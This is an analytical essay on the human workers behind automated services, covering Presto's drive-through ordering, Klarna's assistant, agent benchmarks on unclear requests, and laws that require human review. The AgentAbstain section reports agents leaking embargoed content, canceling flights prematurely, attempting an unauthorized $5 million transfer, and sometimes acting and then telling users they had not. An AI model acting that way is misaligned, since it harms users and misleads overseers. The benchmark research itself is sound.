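Presto Automation sold a voice-ordering system, Presto Voice, to American fast-food chains. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that people had entered every order in the original version of Presto's own technology. A program converted the customer's speech to text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. The program then read a confirmation aloud.

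In June 2023 Presto began piloting a version of its drive-through ordering system that could complete some orders by itself. People still entered about 70% of orders until at least December.

The 70% figure became public on November 17, 2023, when Presto disclosed that "over 70% of orders" needed a human agent. News outlets picked it up, and The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023) named Checkers and Carl's Jr. among the chains that had praised such systems for saving labor. But the figure was too low. Four weeks after the disclosure, Presto clarified that it applied only to the few restaurants testing the new version, and that people handled 100% of orders at most of the others. (Neither figure covers Presto's largest customer, whose restaurants used technology from another company, Hi Auto.)

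The system could not take an order without a worker entering it, so the workers were not a human fallback. They came closer to being one in the pilot, where the software finished about three in ten orders.

Presto had also reported that its system completed more than 95% of orders without "intervention", but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. When it explained this in December 2023, it gave an average of 85% for its own technology, though remote workers were still entering every order at most of the restaurants using it. In January 2023, an executive had objected privately that investors were not being told that "AI is doing NONE of the work". A company can therefore report an excellent request rate by leaving out the people who answer most of the requests. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not fine it.

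By early 2024, Presto Automation (2024) was listing in a quarterly filing the need to reduce the number of remote workers among its risks, along with a severe shortage of cash. Three of its main customers had given notice that they would not renew their contracts. The first did so before the 70% figure came out, so the figure cannot explain all three departures.

Presto then offered a version called Pure AI, which had no remote workers and passed an order to restaurant staff only when the software determined that it could not finish. Presto argued that remote workers could step in before the AI had a chance to complete an order. If they often did, the 70% rate overstated how much help the software needed. They may also have stepped in early because waiting for the software to fail would have delayed customers. In either case, Pure AI moved the fallback work to restaurant employees, who had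 other work to do.

Presto's assets went to an investor group led by Remus Capital after an auction in December 2024. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the deal brought in $18 million and that the renamed private company kept Presto Voice.

### Voice ordering at the large chains

McDonald's tested a different voice-ordering system for three years and ended the trial in 2024. The system's mistakes included trying to add bacon to an ice cream and giving one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Asking the customer "Did you want 260?" would have taken a couple of seconds, but the system evidently did not recognize that the order was odd. A developer could require confirmation of any unusually large order, but confirming every item would slow down the line.

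The large chains had still not settled on voice ordering in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Taco Bell was rethinking a rollout to more than 500 restaurants. But a start-up called Arc had raised $10.76 million and was working with two major chains, each with hundreds of locations. The United States has roughly 200,000 drive-throughs, so the full Taco Bell rollout would cover only about one in 400. McDonald's tested its system before today's models existed, so its decision is weak evidence about what a new system could do.

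Companies also have less to gain from automating a drive-through than a call center. Restaurants still need people to cook and hand over the food, and one of them can take over a difficult order. If an employee has to keep listening in case an order needs help, the restaurant saves less than the share of automated orders suggests.

### Klarna's assistant and its staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024) that the company had needed an average of 3,000 agents, all employed by outside suppliers, and now needed a little more than 2,000. The assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

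So two-thirds of the chats made up less than a quarter of the agents' work. If agents did nothing but answer chats, each one left to them would take more than six times as long as one the assistant handled. The real difference may be smaller, because agents may also handle phone calls and emails that the two-thirds figure leaves out. Still, the assistant probably took the quick questions first. Siemiatkowski's example of a common question was whether a payment had gone through.

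The remaining third is a rough measure of how often customers ended up with staff. It is higher than the 20% that Karpathy expected for call centers, and it seems to have changed little, since Klarna still put the assistant's share at two-thirds in May 2025. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 22% more than at the start of the year. But Klarna's active customers had grown by 32% in a year, so the assistant could have done more work without handling a larger share of the total.

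These are all Klarna's own figures, and "handled" need not mean that customers got what they needed, since a customer who gives up also never reaches an agent. Klarna reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries after the launch, which is some evidence that the assistant was solving problems, although people who give up may not write again either. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it accurately recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He described it "basically as a filter to get to customer support".

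In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new scheme had only two freelance agents at that point, though many people took his announcement as a reversal. The outside suppliers had been providing agents all along, so Klarna had reduced its human fallback without ever removing it, and was now adding a few people of its own.

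Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was more critical, telling CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers to complicated questions and that Klarna had laid off staff who knew the company well. Siemiatkowski maintains that nobody lost their job, because the suppliers moved their agents to other clients. Even if he is right, Klarna lost those agents' knowledge of its business. Leggett also suspected that preparations for Klarna's September 2025 stock market listing had influenced how it presented its savings.

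Klarna credited the assistant with saving $60 million by November 2025, yet its spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Siemiatkowski had explained an earlier estimate of $40 million as the difference between what Klarna expected to spend and what it would actually spend. By that measure, a growing company can save money while its costs rise. Spending grew by 19%, but the number of customers grew faster, so spending per customer fell by about 10%. In the second quarter of 2026, spending was $58 million, compared with $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). These totals cover more than agents' pay, so they do not show whether the human share of the work rose or fell.

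Klarna now has the assistant answer easy questions and presents human help as a "VIP experience". According to CX Dive, it recruits some agents from its own customers, who can take on shifts much as Uber drivers do, and Siemiatkowski told a podcast that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He also plans to rely less on outside suppliers. Klarna's total headcount has fallen from 7,000 to 3,000, but that figure is a poor measure of the human fallback because it excludes the suppliers' agents.

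### Why customers still reach a person

Customers can usually answer questions about their own purchases, so customer service should be one of the best settings for replacing staff with clarifying questions. Some handovers, however, happen because the assistant lacks access to information. OODA Loop notes that Klarna's assistant, at launch, could not tell people why the company had rejected them for certain services, a reason the customers could not supply themselves. Handovers of this kind should become rarer, because Klarna could connect the assistant to the right records and decide what it is allowed to reveal.

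A lack of authority is harder to deal with, because asking the customer more questions will not help. If a customer asks Klarna to cancel a late fee because they were in the hospital, for example, the assistant may have every relevant fact but no authority to make an exception. If the company gives it that authority, the company has to accept the cost of the assistant's mistakes. Air Canada had to pay a customer after its chatbot invented a refund policy, even though the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had done. Because of that risk, a company may keep people in charge of exceptions long after its assistant could make most of them sensibly.

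A dispute can leave the assistant with two conflicting accounts, however many questions it asks. If a customer says a parcel never came and the shop says it did, delivery records may settle the matter. If they don't, a person may have to hear an appeal.

Some customers want to talk to a person even when the assistant could help. Better answers may persuade some of them to stay with the assistant, but the number who ask for a person also depends on how easy the company makes it and, in some places, on the law. Siemiatkowski compares human service to handmade furniture, which people came to value more once factories made cheap furniture. If he is right, this work could last, but not as a fallback in the usual sense, since companies would keep people because customers like dealing with them, rather than to settle cases the AI couldn't.

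### Jobs that end before the AI is ready

When McDonald's ended its trial, any work supporting that system ended too, and restaurant employees went back to taking the orders. Closing the Go and Fresh stores also ended the need to review sales there. In both cases, a count of fallback jobs would fall to zero, just as it would if the software had become perfect. To distinguish a discontinued service from perfect software, one has to check whether the service is still running and still accepts the same range of cases.

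Fallback work can pass to people outside the company that makes the software. Presto's Pure AI eliminated remote workers at the restaurants that used it, but restaurant employees took over the failed orders. With Amazon's carts, shoppers do part of the checking. A company's payroll can therefore shrink while its software makes as many mistakes as before.

Closures of this kind may be common. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Ivanova, only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. The survey did not measure how many projects closed or how many relied on human fallbacks. But fallback staff cost money, so a service that needs many of them is more likely to make a loss and shut down. Fallback jobs look safest where the AI still needs help with most cases, but those jobs may therefore be among the first to disappear.

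Bringing people back is equally weak evidence that an AI system has failed. Klarna's assistant was handling about two-thirds of inquiries both when the company boasted of needing fewer agents and when it began recruiting again. Klarna had changed how much it was willing to spend on the remaining inquiries.

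## Language models given unclear requests

A language model can ask its user a question in ordinary words and understand the reply, which a mail-sorting machine cannot do with the sender of a letter. Language models are therefore the fairest test of the claim that capable systems will ask instead of relying on human fallbacks.

To clarify an unclear request, a model has to notice that information is missing, judge whether it matters, ask a question that recovers it, and use the answer. Weakness in any of these skills can ruin a task, even when a helpful user is ready to answer.

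### One test item, step by step

For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks that language-model agents could already make good progress on. In one spreadsheet task, the full instructions are to make a formatted version of a sheet, with sky-blue header cells (#87CEEB) and every value horizontally centered. The shortened version calls for changing the background color of the header cells but doesn't name a color, and it includes the sentence "Make sure all cell values are in their cells."

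That second instruction should help the agent notice a gap, because values are always in their cells. The missing color is easier to overlook, since any color would satisfy the request as written. The agent then has to judge whether the gap matters. Many users would accept any readable color and find a question tiresome, but this user wants a particular shade.

The simulated user is a second language model that has the full instructions but answers only questions about the deleted details. It replies to anything else by telling the agent to use its best judgment, so a general question like "Could you tell me more?" would probably recover nothing. If the agent asks "Which color code should the headers have?", the simulated user gives the color code. The agent must then apply that color to the right cells and leave the original sheet unchanged.

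The researchers made 285 shortened tasks of this kind, covering general tool use, office work and code repair. They sorted them by what happened when agents attempted them without help. Agents consistently failed 121, had mixed results on 94 and reliably filled the gap themselves on 70. (The researchers chose these proportions, so they do not show how common each kind is in real work.)

Claude Opus 4.5 had completed all 100 of the tool-use tasks with full instructions. It completed 47% of the shortened versions on its own and 78% when it could ask questions. On the 50 tasks where the missing detail was essential, asking raised its success rate from 14% to 70%. Asking therefore made up for more than half of the drop in success, but far from all of it, even though the user was always available and always knew the answer. These figures also overstate the agents' success for a real user who runs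 a task only once, because they count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds.

### Noticing what is missing

How often a model asked questions depended heavily on the kind of work. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked the simulated user at least one question.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
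| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

A model that rarely asks for clarification may still have noticed that a detail was missing and decided to guess. On the code-repair tasks where the missing detail was essential, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time without asking, probably because the surrounding code gave it clues. The option to ask raised its success rate only to 48%, but raised GPT-5.2's from 0% to 71%. A model that often asks in office tasks may rarely ask in programming tasks, so a good record in one kind of work is weak evidence about another.

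Agents seem to find vague details harder to notice than missing ones. The researchers also made versions of the office tasks in which they replaced a detail with a vague phrase, such as "a specific shade of blue" instead of the color code. Gemini 3 Flash completed 19% of these, compared with 30% of the versions with the detail deleted. Although the vague phrases gave agents more information, they often led them to make confident wrong assumptions.

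*AM-Bench* supports the same conclusion with newer models. It rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four agent programs, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for a total of 20,160 runs. Two of the models were from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, two were from DeepSeek and one was from the GLM series. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answers, the study replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average on the full instructions.

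| What was unclear | Success | Estimated success with answers | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

Agents performed better with an ambiguous goal than with a missing one, but answers to their questions would have recovered much less of the lost performance when the goal was ambiguous. With those answers, they would have done better on requests with no stated goal than on requests with an ambiguous one. This is evidence against the claim that asking solves ambiguity, because an agent has less reason to ask about a request that seems complete than about one with an obvious gap.

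Missing constraints were the worst case. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of those runs, slightly more often than with full instructions, but kept within the intended limits in only 4.7%. The test is severe because agents are judged on restrictions that the request never mentioned, which a new employee might break too. Still, the result suggests that an organization should not rely on agents asking questions to protect its confidential files, because an agent will seldom ask about a rule it does not know exists. Locking the files protects them whether or not the agent asks.

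The choice of agent program mattered more than the choice of model. On the unclear tasks, agents asked for clarification in an average of 26.6% of runs in a program called NullClaw and 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The two GPT models had the highest success rates with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on the unclear tasks. A company that picks its agent using a benchmark of well-specified tasks could therefore pick the wrong one for the unclear requests its staff write.

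### Judging whether it matters

A fair test of judgment has to penalize needless caution as well as recklessness. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25%.

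The 17 models scored 45.7% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) did best. Models were generally better at acting when they should (80.6%) than at holding back when they should (59.1%). On average, they got 67% of pairs right when a tool was missing, 51% when the request left out a necessary detail, 39% when it was ambiguous what the agent should do, and 28% when sources contradicted each other.

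Many of these failures were errors of judgment. In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only while working, for example in a file it opened. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received evidence of the problem from one of its tools but continued anyway. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

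Agents also checked too late. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models pointed out the contradiction only after canceling the flight, when the user had already lost the seat. Agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of tasks that only involved reading and reporting. In a simulated bank, three models tried to transfer $5 million that they should not have sent, and failed only because the account lacked the funds.

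The agent held back properly in about 60% of the runs in which it should have. In another 18%, it took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask a question. This is safer than a wrong action, but a human fallback would not know there was anything to take over. In 20%, the agent went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted and then told the user it had not.

The two leading models scored almost the same but behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and held back on 65.4% of the others. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Which is preferable depends on how common bad requests are and how much harm they do. If 50 requests in 1,000 should be stopped, Opus would let through about seven fewer of them than Gemini but fail on about 133 more of the 950 good ones. Opus would then be the better choice only if letting a bad request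 through were at least about 20 times as harmful as failing on a good one, which may be true of bank transfers but probably not of spreadsheet formatting.

Greater general ability did not lead to better judgment. Within each pair, success on the task that called for action was almost unrelated to success on the task that called for holding back. Over successive versions, Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back. Judgment can therefore improve quickly, but operators should not assume that a new model has better judgment just because it solves harder problems.

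Agents take some account of how busy the user is. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was present and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124. The improvement from asking shrank by only about a third, so many of the questions it dropped were unnecessary. It also asked more often when the missing detail was essential than when it could infer the detail.

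### Asking the question and using the answer

On the office tasks, asking more often did not lead to much more success. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of all office-task runs. In the runs where the deleted detail was essential, being able to ask raised its success rate from 5% to 17%, compared with 54% on the full versions of the tasks. The user could have supplied every missing detail, so the agent either failed to get the details through its questions or failed to use them.

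Pu and colleagues used another language model to check the questions for faults. It found badly constructed questions in 45% to 97% of the runs with questions, depending on the model. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. Counting this as a fault is harsh, because a person who needs both a color and an alignment would sensibly ask for them together and interrupt the user once. The more serious faults were asking for too much, which affected 38% of GPT-5.2's runs with questions, and asking for too little, which affected 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Across all the models, asking for too little affected 26% of runs with questions, and 48% when the judge looked only at failures.

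Problems with using the replies were less common. The judge reported that agents failed to work the reply into the task in 7–15% of these runs and misinterpreted it in 8–30%. If the judge is roughly right, developers have more to gain from improving the questions agents ask than from improving how they use the replies. All these models are about a year old, though, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

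### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask clarifying questions. If it is rewarded whenever its answer is correct, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-informed answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a training method, CIGAsk, that adds separate rewards for asking useful questions and for asking at the right time.

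In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, and the table in the company's accounts gave one amount for 2018 and another for 2019. Before training, the model asked for more context, got the same request back in other words, and gave the wrong number. After training, it asked which period the user meant. The user replied "as of December 31, 2019", and the model gave the right number.

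To score a question, a copy of the model whose settings stay fixed estimates how likely the right answer is, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply).

Suppose the copy gives the right figure a probability of 0.3 without the reply. If the reply names the year and raises this to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The training multiplies gains by 0.3, so the question earns a reward of 0.33. If the reply only repeats the request and raises the probability to 0.31, the reward is about 0.01. A vague question therefore earns almost no reward, however polite or relevant it sounds.

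This reward alone would not teach the model when to ask, because it cannot score a conversation without a question. The second reward depends on whether the people who prepared the data labeled the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns only the usual reward for a right answer.

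Li and colleagues tested a small model, with seven billion parameters, on questions about financial tables. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the right answer. Trained only on example conversations, the model scored 0.581 and never asked a question. With rewards for both timing and useful questions, it scored 0.795 and asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without the reward for timing, it asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. Without the reward for useful questions, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model in training scored its own questions, instead of the fixed copy scoring them, the overall score dropped to 0.607.

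The model asks needless questions about 26% of clear requests, and because most requests are clear, roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. A user who gets that many unnecessary questions may start answering carelessly or switch the questions off.

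The trained model asked clarifying questions about only 9.4% of an unfamiliar set of Google queries. Li and colleagues see this as healthy restraint, but it could also mean that the model missed many ambiguous queries. The earlier analysis cited by Kirchhof and colleagues found that more than half of the queries in a similar set were ambiguous.

The reward has to measure what a question achieves, not how well it is written. When Deng and colleagues rewarded their small model for questions that a language-model judge rated as well written, it succeeded on 8.0% of simulated airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without any questions and 17.3% with a reward for information. They also found that the simulated user must not be too helpful. If it reveals the whole goal in reply to any question, the model can earn the reward with generic questions and never learns to identify what the request leaves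 out.

Larger models may need less training, at least to decide when to ask. When Li and colleagues only prompted their small model to choose between asking and answering, it asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. Matsnev's separate ratings for the two kinds of doubt also rely on prompting alone, but they worked much better with larger models. On household tasks, they scored 73% higher than a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking otherwise.

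None of the three training and prompting studies tests the hardest conditions. CIGAsk needs a known right answer and a label for each ambiguous request. These exist for questions about financial tables, but not for a request to plan a holiday or reorganize a filing system. Its simulated user has a precise goal and always cooperates. Li and colleagues have not tested CIGAsk with real people or with models larger than about nine billion parameters.

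### Questions in everyday use

Data from real use doesn't rely on a simulated user, but it has no correct answers to check against. In February 2026, Anthropic reported, based on 500,000 sessions, that its coding agent Claude Code stops to ask on complex tasks more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic warns that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often the agent asks.

Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. A good question might have drawn out some of that information earlier, though the study does not separate missing context from mistakes. Only 5% of interruptions happened because the user wanted something different, a change that no question could have settled in advance.

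More experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step also rose with experience, from about 20% to more than 40%. Experienced users seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in, so the agent's questions did not make their supervision unnecessary.

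Programmers are close to ideal users for an agent that asks clarifying questions, because they are at the keyboard, understand the work and can usually test the result. Even with such users, Anthropic calls getting agents to pursue what people want "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development". An agent that handles insurance claims or hotel bookings will often have to question people who know much less about the task.

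### Diagnosis by questions and tests

Some of the most impressive results for systems that ask questions come from medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several language models to work like a panel of doctors. The models ask questions and order virtual tests before making a diagnosis, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. There were 304 cases, and a panel of 21 American and British generalists got 19.9% right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

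The doctors in the comparison could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. They would probably have done better with their usual resources, but the test did not measure how much better.

Even so, the result challenges the assumption that people handle difficult cases better than the system. Under the test's rules, passing a case from MAI-DxO to a doctor in the test would have cut the chance of a correct diagnosis from as much as 85% to about 20%. If the system still outperformed doctors who had their usual resources, the argument for a human fallback would have to depend on something other than diagnostic accuracy, such as the ability to examine the patient or the authority to order treatment.

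Asking for information is easier in the simulation than in a clinic. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft acknowledged that the test used curated case records rather than live patients. Real patients may forget when the pain began, misunderstand a question or play down how much they drink, and their test results may not arrive until the next day. Participants in the simulation also don't have to notice that information is missing, because they know that every case begins with too little and that their task is to ask for more. In an emergency department, the patient in danger may be the one whose symptoms seem to have an obvious explanation, so nobody thinks to ask further.

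A study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center included real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested from the medical records that a patient's history of lupus explained the illness. But the hospital had already treated that patient, so the model was interpreting what doctors had recorded and could not ask for more information. A fuller test would have the system question patients as they arrive, and would count the times it failed to ask a question it should have asked.

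### Failures on perfectly clear requests

Clarifying questions do not help when a model fails at a request that was already clear. The argument for lasting human fallbacks depends partly on such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how common they are among 18 recent models, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so that a model cannot do well through lucky wording.

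The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on each of four tries, 16 answers in all, the average fell to 85.8%. The models could not reliably solve about one group in seven, although each could solve every group at least some of the time.

This inconsistency is different from ambiguity. The researchers removed questions whose wording or pictures were ambiguous, so the information needed for the right answer was always there. With the J. Smith label, a model could give the same answer every time and still be wrong half the time, because the label does not identify the house. With the mugs, no information is missing, so asking the user a question would only get the request repeated. Better remedies are to run the model several times and compare the answers, give it a tool that counts objects,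 or have someone check.

The failures were also less random than one might assume from the drop to 85.8%. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of groups. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain groups. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. When failures follow patterns like these, an operator can send a person only the kinds of task the model tends to get wrong, such as counting objects in a picture, instead of having someone watch everything.

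The researchers kept only questions that at least one of the models they used to build the test had got wrong, so the failure rate in everyday work should be lower. The results also do not show that people are more dependable than models, and a tired reviewer may not be a better safeguard than running the model again. Human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped every question that more than one volunteer in four got wrong. The volunteers answered each question only once, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been over 16 tries.

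Ambiguity can also make a model inconsistent, so the two problems are hard to tell apart from the outside. On *AM-Bench*'s unclear tasks, the smaller DeepSeek model succeeded at least once in three runs 39.9% of the time, but in all three only 11.0%. Some of that variation probably came from different guesses about what the user meant. When runs disagree, an operator therefore has to check whether the model interpreted the request in different ways. If it did, the system should ask the user what they meant. If the interpretation was the same and the answers still differed, asking the user won't help, and the case needs a better method or a person who can do the work.

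## Rules that require a human, and rules for removing one

Most of the human fallbacks described so far exist because an operator chose to pay for them, but the law can also require one. A legal duty usually depends on the kind of decision, not on how often the system gets it wrong, so the duty continues even if the system becomes more accurate than the person. Removing the person then requires a change in the law, or a rule that sets out in advance what evidence would be enough.

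### Human intervention under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human involvement.

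An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the decision, the law must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

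A lender whose software made one mistake in a million refusals would still have to have a person review the refusal of any applicant who asked. But this requirement may not create many jobs. Suppose a lender refuses 200,000 applications a year, 1% of those applicants contest the refusal, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

The article covers only fully automated decisions, so an organization might try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender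 relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal was separate from the Commission's changes to the AI Act, which became law in July 2026.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organization using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with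 exceptions for some police and border uses.

High-risk systems include stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education, and AI built into certain regulated products. A system in a listed field is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation took effect, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It set new dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14. Most systems on the market before the new dates will be exempt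 until someone changes their design significantly.

Article 14 does not require a person to check every case, and it sets no number of overseers. Good performance does not exempt a system. The Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if that use no longer poses a significant risk, but this would exempt every system in that use, including those that perform poorly.

### The right to reach a person

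Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, took effect in December 2025, and companies have until the end of December 2026 to comply. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. They can use automated assistants, but not as the only channel, and a customer who asks for a person must get one. They must also answer 95% of calls in under three minutes.

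Without the time limit, a company could meet the duty with one employee and a very long queue. Under a law like this, a company would still need people on call even if its assistant could settle every inquiry. It could reduce the number of people by giving customers less reason to ask for one, but not by hiding the option.

### Utah's rule for withdrawing doctors

Utah has instead set rules in advance for removing people from a task. Renewing a prescription normally takes a licensed clinician. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, the state lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with an AI system, at first under doctors' review. The service opened in January 2026. Patients pay $4 and choose from about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

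The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's system renews a prescription. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient what the medicine is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the medicine requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

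The system must hand the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information, if the case is too complex for its preset limits, or if the patient may be having complications from the medicine. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. But if the system cannot read the label or match the patient's name to it, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a doctor, even though a person could perhaps read a smudged label in seconds.

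The agreement withdraws the doctors in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later lengthened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now counts 250 prescriptions separately for each group of medicines, and the office must approve each group's move to the second phase. The office says its clinical pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule" and that a company must normally first reach a numerical threshold for agreement with doctors. Doctronic's agreement includes that measure but gives no number.

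A batch of 250 is too small to rule out rare harm. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 reviews with no dangerous renewals, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%. Counting each group of drugs separately is sensible because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants.

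### Results of the Utah pilot

Withdrawal of human review has been slow. Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, though the company expected to move to full automation soon. Data published by the broadcaster KUER in October and summarized by Nonalgorithmic show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine classes. If those classes are the groups, and only completed renewals count toward the 250, at most two groups could have reached that number by the end of September.

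Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. The 72% figure is hard to reconcile with fewer than 600 completions unless many requests stopped before the system made a recommendation, or the two figures count different things.

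The company prefers to cite 97%, which counts a recommendation as correct if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved.

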